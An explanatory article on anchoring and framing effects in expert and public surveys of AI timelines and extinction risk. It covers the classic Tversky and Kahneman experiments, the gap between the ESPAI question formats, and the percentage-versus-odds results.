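# Anchoring and adjustment bias in forecasts of AI timelines and p(doom)

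## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen or started from, called the anchor. If a question mentions 90%, people tend to give higher answers than if it mentions 1%, even when they think the number mentioned is wrong. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in 1974, and researchers have since found it in house prices, prison sentences and medical diagnoses.

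Anchoring seems likely to affect two kinds of AI forecast. An AI timeline is the date by which a person expects machines to do the work that humans now do, and p(doom) is the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. An estate agent can look up what similar houses sold for, but forecasters have no list of past civilisations that built advanced AI from which to take a base rate (the frequency of an event in comparable cases). Feedback is also slow or absent. Someone who predicts 2047 may not be proved wrong until then, and someone who puts extinction at 5% learns little from another year without it. Finally, people usually answer with a bare number, minutes after reading a question that may contain other numbers. These are reasons to suspect anchoring in AI forecasts, but they don't show that it occurs.

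### The 1974 experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

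The experimenters rigged the wheel in the 1974 experiment to stop only at 10 or 65. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025) reports this detail, which the 1974 account omits. The rigging does not undermine the experiment, since the subjects still had every reason to think the number was arbitrary. The instruction to move up or down from the number is a bit more of a problem, because it told subjects to use the number as a starting point. The standard design in later work leaves that instruction out. It asks whether the quantity is above or below the anchor, then asks for an estimate.

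In the other experiment, Tversky and Kahneman supplied no anchor. They gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is too short to finish the calculation, so the students presumably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. After three terms, the descending group would have reached 336 and the ascending group 6. The median estimate was 2,250 in the descending group and 512 in the ascending group. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted upward far too little.

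Tversky and Kahneman explained both results by proposing that people start from an initial value and adjust it in the right direction, but not far enough. This account is known as anchoring and adjustment. They wrote that the starting point can come from the wording of a question or from a person's own unfinished calculation.

Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain errors about compound events, which matters for anyone who estimates a risk by breaking it into parts. Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red has a probability of 0.48. Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red has a probability of 0.52. Most subjects preferred the seven-in-a-row bet to a simple 50% bet, and the simple bet to the at-least-once bet, so in both cases they preferred the bet they were less likely to win. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from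 the probability of a single draw (90% or 10%) and stay too close to it. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who thinks of a catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all occur would tend to overestimate its probability, and one who thinks of it as a list of separate ways for things to go wrong would tend to underestimate it.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) developed a method for putting a size on the effect. The measure now known as the anchoring index compares two groups who saw different anchors:

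index = (median estimate with the high anchor − median estimate with the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 20 ÷ 55, which is about 0.36. The gap between people's estimates about the United Nations was therefore a little over a third of the gap between two arbitrary numbers. This is not unusually high. Shortform's *Price Anchoring*, a summary of Kahneman's later popular book, reports some results above 50%.

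Jacowitz and Kahneman also added a calibration group, whose members estimated the same quantities without seeing an anchor. They set their two anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so both were within the range of estimates people gave on their own. Comparing the anchored groups with the calibration group shows whether each anchor shifted estimates. The wheel experiment has no such baseline, so it can't rule out that people would have said 25% without an anchor and that only the 65 had an effect.

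The anchoring index can be modest even when two very distant anchors push estimates far apart, because its denominator, the distance between the anchors, is also large.

### Rival explanations

There is much stronger evidence that estimates move towards anchors than for any explanation of why they do. The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. In its more detailed form, a person tests whether the anchor is plausible and, if it is not, moves away from it in steps until a value seems acceptable. Usually a range of values seems acceptable, so the person stops at the edge of that range nearest the anchor.

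If people adjust away from an anchor in steps, those in a hurry should take fewer steps and end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either half or twice the true figure. Estimates averaged about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones, for rivers of the same average length, and a two-minute limit made no significant difference to this gap. One weakness of the test is that people with the time limit worked about twice as fast but did not report feeling more hurried. Still, four null results are hard to dismiss. However, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found that an extra mental load made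 anchoring stronger, as the adjustment account would predict.

The selective accessibility model instead explains anchoring through memory. When asked "is it more or less than 90%?", people consider whether 90% might be right, and so recall facts that fit it. Even if they reject 90%, those facts come to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. A forecaster who has just considered whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030 might think of recent breakthroughs, while one who has just considered 2100 might think of robots that cannot fold laundry. Some evidence for this model is that an anchor mainly affects estimates of the quantity it concerns. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues recount that an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifted estimates of its height but had much less influence on estimates of its width. However, Röseler and colleagues regard the model as falsified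 by failed replications, and the metastudy's results also fit it less well than they fit adjustment.

Another possibility is that people are responding sensibly to the anchor. Someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 40 million has presumably picked that number for a reason, and a respondent who knows little should take it into account. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes one version of this idea, the attitude change model, in which people who are not thinking hard take the anchor as a hint at the true value. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) point out that the sum a plaintiff demands may carry some information about how badly the plaintiff was hurt, so jurors who award more when the demand is higher could be reasoning well. But the paper also cites experiments in which higher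 demands raised the award without changing how severe people thought the harm was.

For surveys of experts, this last explanation matters most because it changes what counts as an error. If a researcher sees the year 2040 in a question and moves towards it on the assumption that the survey's designers know something, the mistake (if it is one) is trusting the designers. In the metastudy, less informative anchors had smaller effects, which gives this explanation some support. But it is incomplete if random numbers from a wheel of fortune also move estimates.

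According to another theory, scale distortion, an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not what they believe, so "30%" seems smaller after they have thought about 90%. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues doubt this because recent trials did not replicate the distortions. In their own experiments, the effect of an anchor also persisted several days later, when a momentary change in how the scale feels should have worn off.

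### How well the effect replicates

Anchoring has held up when other laboratories tested it again, unlike many famous findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated tests of 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. Ten effects replicated consistently, including anchoring. In the anchoring tests, participants estimated four quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in the United States each day, after reading a figure that was plainly too high or too low.

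*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, is the largest synthesis so far, combining 2,601 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, which is large for the field, and it stayed large after they corrected for what they call extensive publication bias. But nearly 94% of the variation between results was more than sampling error would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. The effect was smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, as in the famous wheel-of-fortune demonstration, or a number that people merely saw without comparing it with anything. A year printed in an AI survey question is not random, and respondents have to think about it to answer, so AI surveys are closer to the conditions where the effect is strong.

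### Experts

Anchors also affect experts. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) sent a description of a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and shortness of breath to 461 family physicians in Iowa, 191 of whom replied. The physicians first said whether her chance of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) was above or below a randomly assigned number, either 1% or 90%. They then estimated the chance themselves, and the average estimate was 23% among those given 1% and 53% among those given 90%. The anchoring index, calculated from averages instead of medians, is about 0.34, nearly the same as for the wheel. Telling some of the physicians that a patient advocacy group would review their answers did not reduce the effect.

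Judges seem to respond to anchors similarly. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student, playing the prosecutor, demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime, which is again a little over a third of the distance between the anchors.

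Brewer and colleagues also found that the physicians' choice of treatment did not differ between the two groups, even though their probability estimates differed by 30 points. Estimates and treatment choices were related in general, so the physicians were not ignoring their estimates altogether. An anchor can evidently change the number a person states without changing what the person does, and a survey that records only stated numbers cannot detect this.

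It is less clear whether experts anchor less than other people. A meta-analysis of 29 legal studies by Bystranowski and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise makes a difference. The clearest evidence that experts anchor less comes from *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, a pair of preregistered experiments in which researchers manipulated participants' skill at a perceptual estimation task before testing them on it. The more skilled participants anchored less. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a quantity also anchored less when estimating it.

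Expertise may not protect AI researchers from anchoring when they forecast timelines. Knowledge of the quantity being estimated seems to help, and people can train on a perceptual task because each item has a correct answer. Machine learning researchers know a great deal about neural networks, but they have never been able to practise estimating the arrival date of human-level AI against known answers.

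### Anchoring and framing

A framing effect is any change in answers that comes from asking the same thing in a different way, and anchoring is one of several possible causes. Klein and colleagues' project tested anchoring alongside other effects of wording and treated them as separate phenomena. One of these other effects comes from a 1941 survey, in which 62% of Americans answered "no" when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% answered "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Neither question contains a number, so anchoring cannot explain the gap.

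Other cases are harder to classify. In a 1985 study, researchers asked people how much television they watched each day. One group saw answer options that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other saw options that began at "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. The answers moved towards the numbers shown, but the usual explanation is that people read the options as a guide to what is normal and placed themselves accordingly. That is closer to the sensible inference described above than to a failure to adjust.

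When two versions of an AI survey get different answers, the difference is a measured framing effect. The hypothesis that anchoring caused it needs a separate test.

### What would show anchoring in a survey

A test for anchoring could randomly assign AI researchers to one of two versions of a question about extinction. One version first asks whether the probability is above or below 1%, and the other uses 50% instead. Everyone then answers the same open question, with the same event, time period and units. Because the assignment is random, a gap between the two groups' answers larger than chance would produce must come from the number they saw.

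Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues used this design in eight experiments with 3,299 participants, on subjects such as the economy and donations to charity. Some of their additions would suit an AI survey. They included a group that saw no anchor, as Jacowitz and Kahneman had done. They questioned people again, starting five days after the earlier round ended, to see whether the shift lasted. They also checked whether an anchor for one belief changed unrelated beliefs, which should not happen if the anchor is acting on the belief it concerns. A useful further step would be to tell some respondents that a computer had picked the number at random. If the gap closed for them, the others had probably been treating the number as a hint.

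Comparing two formats of a question is a weaker test of anchoring. Asking some people for a year and others for a probability changes the numbers they see, but it also changes the units of their answer and how they work it out. Tversky and Kahneman made an early comparison of this kind in their 1974 paper, using probability distributions, and most of the evidence on AI timelines also comes from comparing formats.

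## Why researchers give later dates when the survey names the years

### Two ways to ask for a date

Much of the evidence on what AI researchers expect comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main date question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider when this becomes feasible, not when people adopt it.

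The question comes in two versions. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents get a probability, such as 50%, and estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to be that likely to exist. In the fixed-years format, they get a number of years, such as 20, and estimate the probability that HLMI will exist by then. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents about probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half about 10, 20 and 40 years.

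A consistent forecaster would express the same beliefs in either format. Those beliefs can be drawn as a curve showing the probability that HLMI has arrived by each future year, which starts near 0% today and can only rise. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents see a probability and give the year when the curve reaches it. In the fixed-years format, they see a year and give the probability. Someone who answers "20 years" when asked about 50% should therefore answer "50%" when asked about 20 years. The two formats cover different points, but all six should lie on the same curve.

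In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Each person was randomly assigned a question format and, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, kept it throughout to reduce confusion. The two groups should therefore have held the same beliefs on average.

To turn the answers into a forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, a smooth rising curve whose shape depends on two numbers, to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities. They then took the mean probability across everyone's curves at each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

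### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group. Counting from 2023, those points fall in 2040 and 2057.

The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups (1,714 people in all). It is not exactly halfway between 2040 and 2057 because Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities rather than dates. A reader who sees only "2047" cannot tell that the forecast would have been 2040 or 2057 if the survey had used a single format.

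The 17-year gap is also larger than the survey's best-known result, a 13-year shift in the date for HLMI, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Both surveys used both formats, so the formats did not create that shift. The shift was statistically significant within the fixed-probabilities group alone, and even the fixed-years group put HLMI 34 years away, less than the 37 years left under the 2022 forecast. The survey is therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier forecasts than of any particular date.

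The effect had already appeared in the 2016 survey. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) called the two formats logically equivalent but found that they produced different answers on every prediction question and in pilot studies. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among non-experts on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

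A survey with a different definition of advanced AI found an effect of similar size. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked 296 machine learning researchers, most of them in late 2019, when machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. At that rate, someone who would say 50 years in the fixed-years format would say about 21 in the other. In a statistical model that also included demographic details and other features of the survey, only the format significantly predicted a person's date.

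### The statistics are not to blame

The gap between the two formats is already present in the raw answers, before gamma curves are fitted to them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers from 2023. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent expected a 10% chance of HLMI in 5 years, a 50% chance in 20 years and a 90% chance in 50 years. In the fixed-years format, the median answers were 10% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, so it took twice as long to reach a 50% chance.

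Adamczewski did find faults in the fitting. A gamma curve can't generally pass through three points, and the method sometimes matched two of them and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, however, hardly changed the average forecast.

The method of combining people's answers mattered more. Taking the median probability at each year instead of the mean lowers the combined curve in the early years and raises it in the late ones. The 50% date barely moves, though, and Zhang and colleagues also found that two ways of combining their 2019 answers gave similar 50% dates. So of the choices Adamczewski examined, the statistical ones have little effect on the headline date compared with the wording of the question.

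The retail salesperson question shows how far apart the groups were. The median person in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people gave a date earlier than 2043 for the same 50% chance.

### Does anchoring explain the gap?

Tversky and Kahneman compared essentially the same two procedures in 1974. One group estimated 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, they gave either a value they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of falling below, or one they thought it had only a 10% chance of exceeding. Another group received the median of these values and stated the odds that the truth was on one side or the other. If the procedure made no difference, the odds should have been 9:1. The median odds were 3:1, a probability of 75% instead of 90%.

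Tversky and Kahneman had predicted this from anchoring. People asked to name values start from their best estimate and don't move far enough, so their ranges are too narrow. People asked to name odds may start from 50:50 or from the value in the question. Either way, their odds end up too close to even.

The theory predicts that ESPAI's fixed-years format will give a flatter curve, and it does. The median answers take 15 years to climb from 10% to 50% in the fixed-probabilities format and 30 years in the fixed-years format. But a curve can be flatter without reaching 50% any later. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of HLMI is 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, and that each stated probability ends up halfway between the true belief and 50%. The forecaster will say 30%, 50% and 70%. The curve is much flatter, but it still reaches 50% in year 20. The same holds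 for the average of many such forecasters, as long as the pull toward 50% is equally strong in all of them.

Drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities group's three raw medians gives a rough estimate of what that group would have said about 10, 20 and 40 years. To check which kind of pull would fit, the table compares these estimates, with and without a pull, to the fixed-years group's answers.

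| Years from 2023 | Estimate from fixed-probabilities answers | Pulled halfway to 50% | Pulled 40% of the way to 0% | Actual fixed-years answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 37% | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 63% | 46% | 50% |

A pull towards 0% fits all three rows fairly well. People might start from 0%, because HLMI doesn't exist today, and move up too little. A pull towards 50% should raise the 10-year answer and leave the 20-year answer unchanged, but both answers are lower, the 20-year one by 20 points.

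This is a guess that fits three numbers after the fact, and it has at least two problems. One comes from the retail salesperson question, where the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave 90% for 2073 and more than a quarter gave 100%. If everyone's answers were 40% too low, nobody could say more than 60%, so the pull would have to weaken as people became surer of the event.

The error could instead lie in the fixed-probabilities format. Respondents in that format answer in years, so they might start from the present and not move far enough into the future. The medians fit this explanation just as well, since doubling the fixed-probabilities group's times for 10% and 50% gives exactly the fixed-years group's times. We therefore can't tell from the gap between the groups whether the fixed-years group stated probabilities that were too low or the fixed-probabilities group stated dates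 that were too early.

The difference may also have causes other than anchoring. Asking when the chance of HLMI will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can easily write 0% in the fixed-years format, but has to write an enormous number of years in the other format. Some people did, and the mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years. Others may have accepted the suggestion and named an ordinary date. If so, the format would produce earlier dates even if nobody started from a number and adjusted.

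### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

ESPAI contains another pair of questions that should get similar answers but don't. In 2023, 774 respondents gave dates for full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, 69 years after the equivalent date for HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

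Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. If anything, FAOL should come first. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts surprising and say they don't know what causes it. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, and it is much larger than the effect of the formats. It appears within each format. When the survey named probabilities, the median 50% date was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. When it named years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

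*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats FAOL as the more demanding event because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's definitions of both events tell respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have misread the question and thought about adoption anyway, since "automation of labour" brings to mind workers losing their jobs.

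Anchoring is a possible explanation because respondents gave dates for several occupations before they reached the FAOL question. They started with truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an existing occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, and gave a date for that too. A respondent who has just written "100 years" for that occupation might well give a similar number for FAOL. People asked about HLMI did not answer these occupation questions first.

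But staying close to 100 would be sound reasoning, because machines can do all jobs only when they can do the last one. Anyone who expects that to take 100 years should give at least 100 years for FAOL. If there is a mistake, it may be in the HLMI answers. People who have to date "every task" with no preparation may think of typical tasks and forget the hardest ones. Tversky and Kahneman's account of compound events also implies that HLMI dates are too early, since it holds that anchoring makes people overestimate the chance that every step will occur. On this view, the FAOL questions partly correct the error by making people think about a hard case.

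In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in North America put HLMI 74 years away, but the automation of a single job, AI researcher, about 124 years away. This makes even less sense than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since HLMI includes doing AI research. People seem to give later dates when they think about whole jobs, whether the question concerns one job or all of them, which suggests that the date for the last occupation isn't the whole explanation.

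The HLMI question was also the only one that told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Someone who considers war or economic collapse a real possibility would give an earlier date under that assumption, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. An experiment could separate these causes by asking one random group about FAOL without the earlier questions, and another about HLMI after they had dated the last task that machines would master. If the order of questions is responsible, the dates should move closer together.

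The FAOL answers also help to test whether the years in the fixed-years format act as anchors. The survey named 10, 20 and 50 years, all sooner than the median answer of 70 years in the fixed-probabilities format. If respondents anchored on the named years, they should have expected FAOL sooner. Instead, the fixed-years format again produced later expectations. Its median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, while answers in the fixed-probabilities format imply about 23%.

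Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools them with equal weight, which gives a 50% date of 2073. A single date may not be useful when the two framings give such different dates, and Adamczewski concedes that a purist could call expert opinion undefined here. But if the dates are reported separately, readers may see only one of them. Adamczewski found that six of seven articles citing either 2023 date gave only the one for HLMI.

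### Which format is more accurate?

Nobody knows yet which of the two question formats is more reliable. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier forecasting research, so they averaged the two. AI Impacts also says it doesn't know.

The 1974 experiment offers a little evidence about which format is more accurate, because its questions had known answers. People who named values that they thought the true answer had a 10% chance of falling beyond were overconfident, since it fell beyond them 24% of the time. People who stated probabilities for given values were underconfident, since events to which they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. Stating probabilities came somewhat closer to the truth, which slightly favours the fixed-years format. However, these results are about the width of people's ranges, while the puzzle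 in ESPAI is about where the middle of the range lies. Estimating a known quantity, such as the distance to Peking, is also not much like forecasting when machines will do every job.

Recent events favour the format that produces earlier dates, but only indirectly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. In the 2024 ESPAI, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

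Todd did not compare formats. If forecasts in general were too late, the format that produces earlier dates looks better, but a format that always gives earlier dates will do well whenever progress is fast and badly whenever it is slow. Researchers in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys. Someone choosing between the formats at that point might reasonably have preferred the one that gives later dates.

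A proper comparison would use the narrower milestones in ESPAI, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Grace and colleagues combined the formats in all the 2023 results they displayed, but Adamczewski has published the source data, so other researchers could score each format separately. They would need to include every milestone whose forecast date has passed, because counting only those that AI has reached would leave out early dates that proved wrong and so favour the fixed-probabilities format.

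## Extinction risk as a percentage or as odds

Changing the format of ESPAI's date question doubled the expected wait for HLMI. A survey about human extinction found a far bigger difference. Members of the public gave a median probability of extinction by 2100 of 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when the same group answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events.

### The survey

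The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey alongside a tournament on threats to humanity. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and tried to persuade each other. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. They also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

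At first the public's answers looked unremarkable. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) gave medians for extinction by 2100 of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, so the public's 5% fell between them. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts, 0.38% among superforecasters and 2% among the public. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled wondering whether the institute had learned anything by asking the experts.

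Karger's team then asked the same group again, but first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median percentage | The same as odds | Median "1 in X" answer | Difference |
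|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 15 million ÷ 20 = 750,000 times |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 30 million ÷ 50 = 600,000 times |

The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage version and 50% in the odds version. People seem to have had a much more stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of what number to attach to it. The odds version may have changed how people used the scale rather than what they believed, as the scale distortion theory would predict.

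### Format, examples or second thoughts

Karger's team changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't separate their effects. Separating them would require four groups, including one that sees the examples but answers in percentages and one that answers in odds without examples. Readers of the institute's announcement proposed two similar versions. One would list the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and the other would use odds but only for fairly common events, such as dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

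Some evidence suggests that the examples affect people's answers. The institute later tried the odds question without the rarest examples, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people chose the lowest number on the list. This looks like anchoring, but Karger pointed out that these people may only have meant that the risk is very low. If so, they were using the list as a ranking and would have chosen the lowest option whatever its value.

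The format probably matters as well. In experiments on everyday hazards, people who answered as "1 in X" gave very different estimates from people who answered as "X in 100,000", and showing them comparison risks did not reduce the difference.

Everyone in the institute's survey also answered in percentages before odds. No group answered the percentage question twice, so part of the drop might come from people thinking again. But second thoughts alone seem very unlikely to turn 5% into 1 in 15 million.

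### Which answer is closer to the truth?

The lower figure may be a correction, since people gave it after learning how rare some events are. Karger suspects that people who name a small percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. As an example, Karger described an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

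But 1 in 15 million is probably too low. Rough estimates put the chance of extinction from an asteroid strike alone at around one in a million per century. Half of the respondents therefore put the risk from all causes combined, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, many times lower than the risk from asteroids. The examples may have lowered answers as much as the percentage scale had raised them.

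Morris and the institute (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describe how both errors could occur. People usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but they give it too much weight when someone asks them to think about the event. On this account, merely asking about extinction raises people's estimates, whatever the format.

Good track records on other questions don't settle which numbers to trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events of all likelihoods. One always forecasts the true probability. The other does too, except that they never go below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

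Those numbers are enormous because very few of the imagined events are rare. A test using only rare events would be much faster. If someone gives 5% to each of 100 unrelated events and none of them happens, the 5% is almost certainly too high, because a correct 5% would produce that result only 0.6% of the time. Karger favours tests of this kind, using risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. At the time of the interview, in September 2024, the psychologist Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on the subject. It had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, but early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. A method that works for bee stings might still fail for AI, but testing it would at least show how people handle small numbers.

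### ESPAI's extinction questions

The most widely quoted expert figure, a 5% chance of human extinction, comes from ESPAI. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second added a 100-year limit, and the third named human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The median was 10% for the version about loss of control and 5% for the other two.

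These medians are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Neither wording contains a probability, so respondents can't have anchored on one in the question. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because people favour round numbers and a slight change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

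Every respondent also gave a probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example, and the median was again 5%. Half of them answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, cites this order to show that the survey doesn't dwell on extinction from the start. Comparing the two halves could also test for framing, since their probabilities should differ if thinking about milder harms first changes people's answers.

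Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also complained that some require respondents to assume HLMI will one day exist. Under that assumption, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion.

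The assumption about HLMI probably doesn't explain the 5% median. It applies to the question about extremely bad outcomes, but the broad extinction question mentions only "future AI advances" and got the same median. Dietterich's wider complaint is harder to answer. A researcher who would never have brought up extinction has to put a number on it, and any number above zero can count as concern. This would be a framing effect, but not anchoring in the usual sense, because the suggestion comes from the topic rather than from a number. Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether AI researchers take the risk seriously. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate to within a few percentage points, or even a factor of ten.

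### Does 5% mean 5%?

One reader of the institute's announcement of its results asked whether high expert estimates of AI risk were just an effect of anchoring. On this view, people who see a percentage scale think of numbers between 1 and 99, so an expert who considers extinction possible but extremely unlikely writes 2%, and might have written "1 in 50,000" if the question had asked for odds.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts had thought about the risks beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez, the institute had not yet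 tried the odds question on either group.

Grace answered the same charge in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One reply is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. This is an argument against rounding as the explanation, but anchoring doesn't require rounding. A person might start near the middle of the scale, move down until the number feels small, and stop at 5%. Khan's 15% suggests that a number can feel small while being quite large. The public survey is also a problem for Grace's argument, because its respondents went from a median of 5% to a tiny fraction of 1%.

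Grace also argues that if 5% really means less than 1%, the higher answers need explaining too. Many respondents gave answers such as 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of them were confused attempts to express a minuscule risk. This argument is convincing for the worried respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the broad ESPAI question had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Even if everyone who answered 5% or less meant zero, the mean would drop by at most 5 points, to about 11%.

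The median is more fragile. Suppose 40% of respondents answered below 5%, 20% answered exactly 5%, and 40% answered above it. If everyone who answered 5% or less meant one in a million, that would be 60% of respondents, so the true median would be one in a million. Grace thinks it would be strange to find many people above 10% and few around 5%, but a field split between people who dismiss the risk and people who fear it could produce that pattern.

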